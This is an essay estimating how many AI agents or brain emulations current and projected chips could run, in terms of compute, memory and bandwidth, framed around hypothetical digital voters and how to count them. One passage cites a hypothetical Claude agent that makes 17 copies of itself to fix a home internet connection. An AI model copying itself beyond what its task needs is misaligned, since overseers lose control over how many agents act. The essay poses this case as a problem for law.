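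Dean expected the leading AI company to use 6% of its computing to run AI researchers. In the first quarter of 2027, the equivalent of 400,000 H100s would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. By the last quarter, a million H100-equivalents would run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. At human thinking pace, the same total output would support about 8 million minds at the start of the year and 31 million at the end, or 20 and 31 per H100-equivalent. Those figures are between the METR-based and thinking-pace estimates, though Dean assumed much larger models than Epoch AI did (10 trillion parameters in early 2027 and 2 trillion by the end of the year) and chips designed for inference.

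Dean's summary gives a higher figure for the end of 2027, about a million copies that each run at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. That is 2.6 times the total output of the 600,000 copies in the detailed forecast. The summary's speeds also imply that people think at 600 words a minute instead of 380.

Slowing the copies down increases their total output, because fast copies waste capacity. In Dean's example, a thousand of the inference chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, and the slower copies would produce about 15 times as many tokens in total. A company doing research might accept the lower output to get answers sooner, but an owner who wanted votes would choose the slow copies, which would still think at five times human pace.

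If the company also used its other chips to run digital voters, and those chips worked equally well, it could run roughly 500 million minds at human speed by the end of 2027. That is more than twice the number of active registered voters in the United States.

### What newer models and agents use

More recent estimates can use measured speeds. In May 2026 Epoch AI modelled how fast Kimi K2.6 would run on the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It adjusted its estimates to fit 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model, Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

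A Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, according to Dean's figures. With that ratio, we can convert Epoch AI's results into a number of minds running at human thinking speed.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Minds at thinking pace | Minds per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2.4 billion | 280 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 710 million | 84 |
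| 128,000 | 500 million | 59 million | 7 |

Every mind in the table runs the same model, but the number of minds per chip varies by a factor of 40 depending on how much text each one reads. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so the model processes the whole text again each time. An always-running mind could avoid most of this repeated processing by keeping its earlier work in memory, if there were enough room. Epoch AI also requires at least 35 tokens a second for each user, about four times the pace of human thought, so minds running at human pace would have to take turns.

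An agent's total token use can greatly overstate how much it thinks, because the total includes the tokens it reads. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, report that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee each month. Their coding agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write. If that ratio holds for all the firm's use, its agents write about 550,000 tokens a day per employee, or three quarters of the 730,000 that one always-running mind would think. Counting the tokens they read as well would make the firm's use look like 230 such minds per employee.

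Over 90% of what those agents read is text that the system has already processed and stored, so it adds little new arithmetic. The agents still read up to 30 new tokens for every one they write. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing it, so an agent that wrote at human thinking pace and read at this rate would need up to 31 times the computing of the agent case. An H100-equivalent that could run 54 minds at thinking pace might then run only 1.7. A digital voter that spent its time reflecting or talking would read much less than a coding agent.

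Outsiders can also easily misjudge a company's ratio of tokens read to tokens written. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Assuming that agents read 25 tokens for each one they write, Epoch AI estimates that they write about 1 million tokens per employee per day. With SemiAnalysis' ratio of 300 to one, the estimate would be fewer than 80,000.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures agents' running time, which avoids having to decide which tokens to count. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily users at OpenAI regularly ran several agents in parallel for a combined total of more than 60 hours in a single day. That is equivalent to one person running more than two and a half agents around the clock.

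Even with good records, there may be no fixed number of tokens that corresponds to an hour of human work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The most expensive run of a problem typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Some models averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Human experts' estimates of how long a problem would take predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the problems they rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. It is therefore risky to multiply the tokens for one human hour by eight, as the METR-based count does.

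### Why the first human-level agents might be scarce

Earlier estimates often assumed that the hardware used to train a model would then run an enormous number of copies of it. *Counting AGIs* quotes one estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected the hardware used for training in about 2027 to run "millions of instances" at 10 to 100 times human speed. On this view, almost all the computing needed for a capable mind goes into training it.

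Reasoning at run time could raise the computing needed for each human equivalent. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and developers can sometimes get better answers by allowing longer reasoning or more attempts. A developer might therefore reach human-level ability earlier than expected, but with a system that needs a vast number of tokens to perform at that level. The hardware would then support few human equivalents, even if it could run millions of copies of a weaker model.

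Suppose the first agent to match a human expert needs 2.4 billion tokens a day, a hundred times as many as the most wasteful case in the METR-based count. Each mind would then need 60 H100-equivalents. The 480,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate would run about 8,000 minds, enough to overturn the margin in Florida's 2000 presidential election but less than 1% of Goa's voter roll.

The scarcity might not last. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold disadvantage would disappear in less than two years. Larger models can also need less reasoning. Anthropic's Mythos may cost five times as much per token as the company's Opus models, but it can solve the same problem with fewer tokens, which cancels much of the difference, according to SemiAnalysis'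 *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*.

It is also unclear how much an agent's ability improves with extra tokens. When Bai and colleagues compared runs of the same problem, success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, so some of the spending was waste that a better agent could avoid. These differences arose by chance, so they don't refute the scarcity argument. An agent trained to use longer reasoning well might gain more from it.

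The argument matters most if a digital mind must perform at the level of a human expert to vote. If less able minds could vote, their owners would have no reason to pay for the extra reasoning.

### What "human-level" takes for granted

None of these conversions shows that an agent has a human's full range of abilities. Epoch AI says its 7 million AI workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because current systems fail at some tasks however much computing they get.

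One missing ability is dependable work over long stretches. *Agent economics*, a rough model on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an agent's reliability has a half-life. If the chance of success halves with every additional h hours of work, the chance of finishing a task of T hours is:

chance of success = 2^(−T ÷ h)

The expected number of attempts per success is the inverse of the success probability, 2^(T ÷ h). A task five half-lives long takes 32 attempts on average, and one ten half-lives long takes 1,024. A human's cost grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, so beyond a certain length, agents quickly become more expensive than humans. By this formula, a tenfold cut in the price of computing extends that length by only about 3.3 half-lives. In the formula, each attempt is a fresh start, so an agent that could notice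 and repair its own mistakes would do better.

*Agent economics* argues that a much longer half-life depends on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Some people expect this to take another 5 to 20 years to develop. A human employee remembers mistakes and gradually gets better at the job. An agent can consult notes about earlier work, but its parameters normally don't change after training.

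Agents are also poor at judging their own progress. Bai and colleagues asked models to predict how many tokens a task would take. The predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Agents generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models cannot reliably detect when to stop. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

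People are giving agents longer assignments. By May 2026, about 26% of the individual users whom OpenAI sampled had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated those times, and the figure counts requests whether or not the agent succeeded.

Some of these weaknesses would hardly matter to an owner who only wants votes. Choosing a candidate doesn't require a week of reliable software engineering, and an agent that never learned from experience might be easier to keep loyal. But a legislature deciding which software deserved a vote would care about these weaknesses. If it required continual learning, the extra computing would have to be added to the FLOP/s per running mind, and no current measurement shows how much that would be.

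## Why memory limits how many minds run at once

A chip can run out of memory for more minds before it runs out of computing power. Each language-model agent needs its own record of what it has read and generated, which takes up the chip's fast memory. When agents have long histories, a rack of chips can hold fewer than a hundredth as many as the usual rule of two FLOP per active parameter suggests.

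### What copies share and what each one keeps

Copies of the same model all use the same parameters, also called weights, so the hardware needs to store the weights only once. Each instance also needs a key-value cache (KV cache) of its own. For every token in an instance's context, which is the text it can currently draw on, the cache holds intermediate results that the attention step will use again. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text afresh before writing each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the context, which gives:

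instances = (memory − weights) ÷ state per instance

state per instance = tokens of context × bytes per token

Sharing the weights saves time as well as space. A chip has to read the weights from memory before it can calculate with them, and one read can serve a batch of instances. In Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, moving the weights takes 868 milliseconds for every 1,000 tokens that each user receives, however many users there are. Reading each user's own cache adds about half a millisecond. Serving 869 users therefore takes about one and a half times as long as serving one.

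Benchmarks show the same effect. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the industry consortium MLCommons published for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. With five requests running at once, the system wrote 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each request. With 1,536, it wrote nearly 49,000, or 32 for each. The slower replies might worry a company selling a chat service, but someone who wanted votes would have 300 times as many minds, each still writing almost four times faster than the 8.4 tokens a second that Epoch AI equates with human thought.

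### One rack, with short and long contexts

Kimi K2.6 is an open model, so its memory needs are public. Its trillion weights take half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes in total. Its cache takes 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. A rack of 72 GB300 chips, a later version of the GB200, has 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Loading the weights leaves 20.2 terabytes free.

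- With a context of 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words), 20.2 terabytes ÷ 0.28 gigabytes = 72,000 instances.
- With a context of 128,000 tokens (about the length of a novel), 20.2 terabytes ÷ 4.48 gigabytes = 4,500 instances.

The FLOP-based count for the same rack is much higher. The rack's peak is 1.08 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. At 64 billion FLOP per token and 8.4 tokens a second, one mind needs 5.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so at a utilization of 0.3 the rack could run 600,000 minds.

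| Tokens of context | Cache per mind | Minds per rack | Minds per chip | FLOP-based count ÷ memory-based count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.28 GB | 72,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 25,000 | 0.88 GB | 23,000 | 320 | 26 |
| 128,000 | 4.5 GB | 4,500 | 63 | 130 |
| 262,000 | 9.2 GB | 2,200 | 31 | 270 |

Memory explains only part of this gap, because the two-FLOP rule leaves out attention. Based on Epoch AI's figures, including attention would lower the FLOP-based count for a 128,000-token context to about 10,000. That is still about twice as many minds as fit in the rack's memory.

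Keeping the caches in memory is still worthwhile. At 128,000 tokens, it allows 63 minds per chip, or about 25 per H100-equivalent. Reprocessing the whole text for every request would allow only 7 per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch AI's throughput figures.

A mind that never stops thinking would fill these contexts quickly. At 8.4 tokens a second, it would write 8,000 tokens in 16 minutes and 128,000 in a little over four hours. After a year its cache would need 9 terabytes, so a rack could hold only two such minds, even if a model could use a context that long. A mind that runs constantly therefore has to summarise or discard most of its past, and the number of voters per rack depends heavily on how much it keeps.

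Fresh copies of a single agent have the same history, so the hardware could store it once, just as it does the weights. If the copies shared 120,000 of their 128,000 tokens, each would need only 0.28 gigabytes of its own, and about 72,000 copies would fit again. The saving shrinks as the copies go on to think different thoughts.

### How quickly a full memory can be read

A mind that fits in memory also has to run fast enough. To write one more token for every instance, the rack reads the weights once and every instance's cache once. The rate is therefore:

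tokens per second per instance = memory bandwidth ÷ (weights + instances × state per instance)

Bandwidth is the amount of data that the chips can move out of memory each second. When a GB300 rack's memory is full, generating one token for every instance means reading all 20.7 terabytes, whether they hold many short contexts or a few long ones. The rack's rated bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second is enough for 28 tokens a second per instance. But when Epoch AI fitted its model to real benchmark runs, the chips achieved only about 30% of their rated bandwidth. That lowers the rate to about 8 tokens a second, which happens to be almost exactly the pace of human thought. A full rack can therefore run about as many minds at human pace as it can hold.

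Developers can partly get around the bandwidth limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing. It doesn't make room for more caches, so by itself it would make an owner's voters faster without increasing their number.

Cheaper storage can hold some of the data that doesn't fit in high-bandwidth memory. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, in which a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips handled 512 coding sessions for eight hours. When the server used only its high-bandwidth memory, 60% of its input processing repeated work it had already done in the same sessions. Adding a shared store of flash drives let it generate 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour, though WEKA has a commercial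 interest in that result. Flash is much slower than high-bandwidth memory, so it works better for agents that are waiting for something than for agents that are thinking continuously.

### Why newer chips gain more than their FLOP/s suggest

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the remaining 140 hold 31 minds with contexts of 128,000 tokens each, or about four minds per chip. Each GB300 in a 72-chip rack holds 63 such minds, 16 times as many as an H100, although it is only 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. It holds more because it has more memory and because the rack spreads one set of weights over 72 chips instead of eight.

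A large enough model won't fit in an older server's memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and chips of the H100's generation struggle to run it, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. At half a byte per parameter, its weights would take 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of eight H100s.

Epoch AI built the Inference Performance Index to account for this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, based on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, each simulated request has 262,000 tokens already in its cache and adds about 1,000 more. On this workload, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, an improved H100 with more memory. Nexithon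 Technologies puts the GB300's advantage over the original H100 at about 25-fold. It also reports that a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though both use the same generation of silicon.

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's total capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while 8-bit computing grew only 2.6-fold. The 90% interval for the larger figure is 4.2 to 5.1, according to iXBT. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, provided about 73% of the capacity for serving agents and 50% of peak computing. An estimate of the growth in potential voters based on FLOP/s alone would have missed more than half of that year's increase.

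The index describes what the hardware could do in principle. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300's actual throughput was about half the modelled figure. The index also doesn't account for some chips having more mature software than others.

A separate benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, measures how many agents a system can sustain at an acceptable speed by replaying real coding sessions whose contexts grow beyond 100,000 tokens. A GB300 supported 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, while an H200 supported 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That 41-fold gap is much wider than the index's eightfold one, probably partly because the benchmark sets minimum speeds, such as the 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent that NVIDIA mentions, which an older chip can meet for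 only a few agents at a time. Voters thinking at 8.4 tokens a second would need less speed, so old chips may be more useful for them than this comparison implies. The recorded sessions also include pauses while agents wait for other software, and a mind that thought without pausing would use more of the chip.

### How many agents the world's memory could run

AI chips had a total memory bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes a second by early 2026, and it was growing 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI derives the total from chip shipments, so it includes some chips not yet installed.

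That figure gives a rough upper limit on how many minds could run at once. A Kimi K2.6 agent with a context of 128,000 tokens, thinking at human pace, reads its 4.5-gigabyte cache 8.4 times a second, which takes 38 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. If every chip achieved 30% of its rated bandwidth, the whole stock could run about 560 million such agents. That is more than twice the number of active registered voters in the United States, but well below the number on India's electoral roll. The actual number of agents would be lower because the chips must also read the model's weights. With contexts of 8,000 tokens, the limit rises to almost 9 billion.

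*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI on 2 October 2026, gives a fuller estimate. It concludes that the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, the most capable ones available. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding assistants such as Claude Code. The calculation starts with memory shipments because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It converts the shipments into the number of GB300-equivalent chips they could supply, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run.

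Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives nearly 2 billion as the upper bound, for agents running on cheap models. The choice of model therefore changes the count by a factor of 11 to 58.

If the world's shipments of this memory over three years all went to frontier agents, they would support at most slightly more agents than the 158 million Americans who voted in 2024, and possibly only a fifth as many. With the model that needs less memory, they would support twice as many agents as India has registered voters. Both totals assume that every chip is installed and runs agents. Li and Bye warn that data-centre construction could delay this.

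They also estimate that if a fifth of the computing served paying customers at the prices developers now pay, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that by the hours worked by a fifth of the frontier agents gives $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on which end of the revenue range goes with which end of the range of hours. These are selling prices, and someone who already owned the chips would pay much less.

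A FLOP-based count for the same hardware would be far higher. If Li and Bye's DeepSeek figure is based on about 57.5 agents per chip, as in AA-AgentPerf, then 1.9 billion agents correspond to 33 million GB300s, or about 83 million H100-equivalents. In the agent case, those chips would run 5 to 25 billion minds, at least 29 times Epoch AI's highest count of frontier agents. Some of the difference is probably due to speed, because commercial agents usually run faster than human thought.

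More memory may be hard to buy. Micron, a memory maker, expects shortages of memory and storage to worsen in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. An owner trying to run enough digital minds to outnumber human voters would have to compete with AI companies for the same supply.

### Why copied emulations lose the saving

Agents are cheap to multiply because everything that distinguishes one copy from another is in its cache. In Kimi K2.6's case, a mind with a 128,000-token context adds less than 1% to the memory that the shared weights already occupy. A brain keeps its memories largely in the strengths of its synapses. Two copies of an emulation would begin with identical synapses, but each would change its own as it learned. If the hardware stores a full set for every copy, the formula becomes:

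instances = memory ÷ memory for a whole emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, which would take 387 GB300 racks, or nearly 28,000 chips. Every additional copy would need the same number. The 33 million GB300 chips implied by Epoch AI's estimate would therefore hold about 1,200 emulations. That many votes could have overturned the 537-vote margin in Florida in 2000, but they would make up only about 0.1% of Goa's electoral roll.

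Bandwidth could reduce the number further. If the program had to read the full 8,000 terabytes for each of Sandberg and Bostrom's thousand updates a second, one emulation would need 8 million terabytes a second. All the AI chips shipped by early 2026 could then together run fewer than nine emulations. A program that reads a synapse only when a spike arrives would need at most a thousandth of that bandwidth at Carlsmith's firing rates.

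Copies might still be able to share some memory if the hardware stored one complete original and, for each copy, only the synapses that had changed. If 1% had changed, each copy would need about 80 terabytes, and the same 33 million chips would hold around 118,000 emulations. This estimate is optimistic, because the 8,000 terabytes include the momentary state of each synapse, which would start to differ between copies almost immediately. Reading the shared synapses once for many copies would also be difficult, because copies with different thoughts would have spikes arriving at different synapses and would often need different data at any given moment.

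Agents would face the same problem if they learned by changing their weights. If each mind had its own 500-gigabyte set of weights, a GB300 rack would hold 41 minds instead of 4,500 with the 128,000-token context. If learning changed only 1% of the weights and the rack stored just those changes, each mind would need another 5 gigabytes and about 2,100 would fit. A law that gave the vote only to software that could learn continually could therefore halve the number of voters per rack or reduce it to about a hundredth, depending on how the learning worked.

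## Voters that run slowly, rarely or in reduced form

The estimates so far charge each voter for 8,760 hours of thought a year, although filling in a ballot takes a few minutes. Nothing in an election requires a voter to be awake for the rest of the year. If owners can slow, pause or shrink their digital minds, the cost becomes:

yearly cost per voter = price of a mind-year × speed × share of the year spent running × relative size + storage

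Speed is measured relative to human thought, and relative size is the ratio of the mind's FLOP/s to a standard mind's. An owner who wanted votes would push every factor as low as the law allowed, so the price of a vote would depend largely on who legally counts as a voter.

### Slow minds

Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulated people, describes "milli-ems" that run at a thousandth of human speed. Because hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed, each would need about a thousandth of the hardware that a human-speed em needs. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson suggested that a copy made for one job could then retire to a slow life of leisure, which would cost less. Holden Karnofsky borrows the idea in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, where temporary digital people finish a task and retire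 to a pleasant virtual life, "running very slowly (and cheaply)".

A retiree that kept its vote would need very little computing power. At a hundredth of human speed, a brain-match mind needs 10^13 FLOP/s. An H100 could do only a third of the arithmetic for one such mind at full speed, but it could do the arithmetic for 30 at this slower speed. Ten minutes of thought would take the retiree nearly 17 hours, which is still fast enough to choose a candidate. The same amount of thought would take a milli-em, which runs at a thousandth of human speed, about a week.

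Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an em running at half speed needs half the computing but just as much memory, so once memory is the main cost, slowing it further saves almost nothing. From the relative prices of computing and memory, Hanson estimated that the slowest ems would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. A voter would experience about three milliseconds a year at the middle estimate and about half a minute a year at a millionth of human speed, which would leave little time to think about politics.

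An owner who kept slow minds in high-bandwidth memory would reach the limit much sooner. A GB300 rack full of agents with long contexts has no room for more, however slowly they think. To get the full saving, the owner would have to run each mind in bursts and keep it in cheaper storage the rest of the time. Running a mind at human speed for 14 minutes a day takes as much arithmetic as running it at a hundredth of human speed all day.

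Running in short bursts suits agents better than emulations because agents load much faster. A flash drive that holds 30 terabytes and reads 7 gigabytes a second could load the 4.5-gigabyte cache of a Kimi K2.6 agent with a 128,000-token context in under a second. A spiking-network emulation, at 8,000 terabytes, would fill 267 of these drives. Loading it would take more than an hour even if all the drives were read at once, so waking it for 14 minutes would make little sense.

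### Minds that wake only to vote

A mind that runs for one day a year needs 1/365 as much computing as one that runs all year. If owners could spread those days over the year, 365 such minds could take turns on the hardware needed to run one mind continuously.

An election on a single day prevents this, because all the voters need hardware on the same day. The owner could rent chips for that day, if enough were available, or shorten each mind's turn. A 12-hour polling day allows 72 ten-minute turns. Matching the number of active registered US voters would then take about 10,000 to 50,000 H100s in the agent case, compared with 0.7 to 3.5 million for minds that run all the time. Postal or early voting would allow more turns and require fewer chips.

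Hanson expects employers to save in a similar way. He told io9 that an em who works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour of work as one who also rests for 16 hours. An owner could start a copy on election day and delete it after it voted. A country that let digital minds vote might well forbid deleting them, but the owner could then pause the copy instead.

Many digital minds might run part-time even if nobody were trying to save money. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) assumes that a virtual friend would be active six hours a week, because people spend limited time with friends. At that rate, 28 virtual friends could share the hardware of one always-running mind. He assumes two hours a day for a robot assistant and continuous running for "free agents", which pursue their own goals. A virtual researcher might experience ten subjective years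 per calendar year, which would cost about ten times as much as running a human-speed mind, but it would still have one vote.

### What a paused mind costs

A paused mind needs only storage. The table uses an illustrative price of $100 per terabyte per year, which includes equipment and upkeep.

| Saved mind | Storage | Cost per year | Cost per year for 211 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 agent, 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 3 cents | $6 million |
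| Kimi K2.6 agent, 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 45 cents | $95 million |
| Llama 3 70B agent, 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | $4.20 | $890 million |
| Emulation that stores only the 1% of synapses that differ from the original's | 80 TB | $8,000 | $1.7 trillion |
| Complete spiking-network emulation | 8,000 TB | $800,000 | $170 trillion |

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes Llama 3 70B, an older open model, as having 80 layers with 8 attention heads each, and every head passes on 128 numbers. Storing a key and a value for each head at 16 bits per number takes 328 kilobytes per token. Kimi K2.6 has 14 times as many parameters but needs only a ninth as much storage per token, so a smaller model can take more storage to pause.

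An owner could store an agent even more cheaply by keeping only its text. A context of 128,000 tokens is about half a megabyte, which would cost a fraction of a cent to store for a year. To restart the agent, the model would have to process the text again to rebuild its cache. By the two-FLOP rule, this would take an H100 about half a minute for Kimi K2.6, though attention would add to that.

Pausing emulations barely increases the number an owner can afford if each is stored in full. A budget of $1 billion a year would store 1,250 of them without running any. But if the owner paused each copy at the moment of copying, all the copies would be identical, and the hardware would need to store only one file and a count of the voters it represented. Raising that count from a million to a billion would cost nothing. A law that counted stored minds as voters would therefore put no limit on the electorate,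 so any workable rule has to require minds to run for some time.

### The smallest mind that qualifies

Shrinking the mind also saves money. An eligibility test for voters might resemble Shiller's definition of a digital mind, which scores a system from 1 to 3 on each of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to deal with an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He wrote this scale to estimate how many digital minds there might be and does not propose it as a test for voters.

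If a law adopted the scale with a pass mark of 10 out of 15, a system could pass with top marks for personality and learning, a middling mark for goals, and the lowest marks for intelligence and dealing with its environment. Its owner would have no reason to pay for a better system. Shiller himself counts an unintelligent system as a digital mind if it has a coherent personality and learns from its interactions.

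For a small mind, Shiller uses Llama-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second. At human thinking pace, it would need only about 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, between an eighth and a fortieth of the agent case. An H100 could do the arithmetic for about 2,500 such minds, though their caches would probably fill its memory first. For the much larger Llama-3 405B, Shiller gives 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but his own formula gives a tenth of that.

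The brain-match case might also require less computing. Shiller points out that much of the brain controls the body, and that people born with only one hemisphere can function normally. He suggests that the parts needed for a mind might take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, a hundredth to a tenth of the whole-brain figure.

These savings multiply, so a mind a tenth of the standard size that ran only one day a year would need 1/3,650 as much computing as a standard mind that ran all year.

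### Rules that raise the price

A legislature could block these savings by requiring each voter to run for a minimum number of subjective hours a year. If the minimum were 1,000 hours, each mind would need at least 11% of the computing used by a mind running at human speed all year. A minimum running time alone would let the owner slow the mind down during those hours, and a minimum speed alone would let a mind think at human pace for ten minutes and then stop.

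A minimum running time would require someone to check that the minds had run, because owners would have a reason to falsify their records. In the io9 interview, Hanson warns that a minimum wage for ems would similarly tempt businesses to use hidden copies, and that preventing this might take draconian enforcement.

If a mind needed 18 years of experience before it could vote, creating voters would take far more computation, at 18 mind-years each. An agent thinking at human pace would generate about 4.8 billion tokens in that time.

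The owner could shorten the wait by running the mind faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through 18 years in under a week. If hardware cost is proportional to speed, the total cost is still that of 18 mind-years of computing, because the owner needs a thousand times the hardware for a thousandth of the time.

Fast copies of language models would cost more to run because they waste computing capacity. In Dean's example, copies running at 45 tokens a second would finish 18 years of human-pace thinking in about 3.4 years. Copies running at 1,350 tokens a second would finish in 41 days, but each would cost about 15 times as much. An owner who planned ahead could avoid most of this extra cost.

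An owner would pay only once for the computing that gives a mind its experience. The owner could run the mind for 18 years, then pause it and wake it only for elections. If it then voted for 36 years, the initial running would average half a mind-year for each year of voting.

The rule has almost no effect if a copy inherits its original's age. One mind could run for 18 years, and the owner could then make a million copies, each legally 18 years old. That works out to less than ten minutes of running time per voter. Hanson applies the same arithmetic to skilled work, where the owner pays to train one emulation as a lawyer and divides the cost among all its copies. An emulation of a 40-year-old might not need to run for 18 years first, because its memories would already cover them. To have any effect, the law would have to count each copy's age from the moment it was made.

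The table shows how much digital minds would have to run under each rule to match the 211 million active registered voters in the United States. The figures are for standard-sized minds and exclude storage and the premium for speed.

| Rule or practice | Mind-years per voter | Mind-years for 211 million voters |
|---|---|---|
| Always running | 1 a year | 211 million a year |
| 1,000 hours a year at human speed | 0.11 a year | 24 million a year |
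| Six hours a week | 0.036 a year | 7.5 million a year |
| One hundredth of human speed | 0.01 a year | 2.1 million a year |
| One day a year | 0.0027 a year | 580,000 a year |
| Ten minutes per election | 0.000019 per election | 4,000 per election |
| 18 years' experience for every copy | 18, once | 3.8 billion, once |
| 18 years' experience, inherited by copies | Almost none | 18, once |

### What counts as one voter

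All these figures depend on being able to count the minds. The natural unit for an emulation is one running copy of the brain, but the right unit for a language model is much less clear, because the same weights serve many conversations at once and a single conversation can move between machines.

Beckmann and Butlin discuss several candidates:

- The model is the abstract function that its architecture and weights define. If it is the voter, every conversation with it belongs to the same voter, and copying adds no votes.
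- A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model over some period. One conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may handle many conversations, so this unit doesn't match anything a user would recognise as an individual.
- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whichever machines do the work.
- A thread is a conversation that can continue through a change of model. If a service switches from a standard model to a reasoning model halfway through, there are two virtual instances but only one thread.

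The philosopher David Chalmers favours the thread in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, along with two newer views that also take account of the persona, the character a model adopts. They argue that the cache carries much richer information from one token to the next than the written transcript. For example, when Llama 3 70B has processed 100 tokens, its next prediction draws on 64,000 links to earlier text.

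They are replying to another philosopher, Birch, who thinks that successive forward passes have too little in common for any lasting mind to connect them. On his view, the persisting character in a conversation is an illusion, so there would be no one to register as a voter.

The number of voters on the same hardware can vary enormously depending on what counts as a voter. A GB300 rack can hold about 4,500 Kimi K2.6 conversations of 128,000 tokens each. If the model is the voter, these all belong to one voter, along with every Kimi K2.6 conversation on other racks. If each physical instance is a voter and the rack counts as one instance, the rack hosts one voter. If each conversation is a voter, the rack hosts about 4,500 at a time, and if each ended after ten minutes and was replaced, it would host about 648,000 in a day. A law that gave the vote to threads or virtual instances would therefore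 need a minimum running time to keep the count stable.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists features that might make simultaneous runs of a model different agents, including separate memories and plans, isolation from one another's information, and divergent behaviour. Fresh copies would differ in few of these ways at first, and in more as they ran. The paper also points out that people may feel able to recognise Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by its behaviour without having settled whether its runs are different agents. An election official could not work out how many voters are present just by recognising a familiar character.

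The same problem arises in law when deciding which AI is responsible for a harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a Claude agent that makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask whether this makes one agent or 18. They argue that no model, instance or thread reliably corresponds to a single set of goals, which is what matters for influencing an agent's behaviour through law. If identical twins each cared as much about the other's success as their own, punishing only one would deter neither, so the law should treat them as a single agent.

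By that reasoning, a million copies with exactly the same goals would share one vote in an election. An owner might get around this by giving the copies different tastes and ambitions while making sure they all preferred the same candidate.

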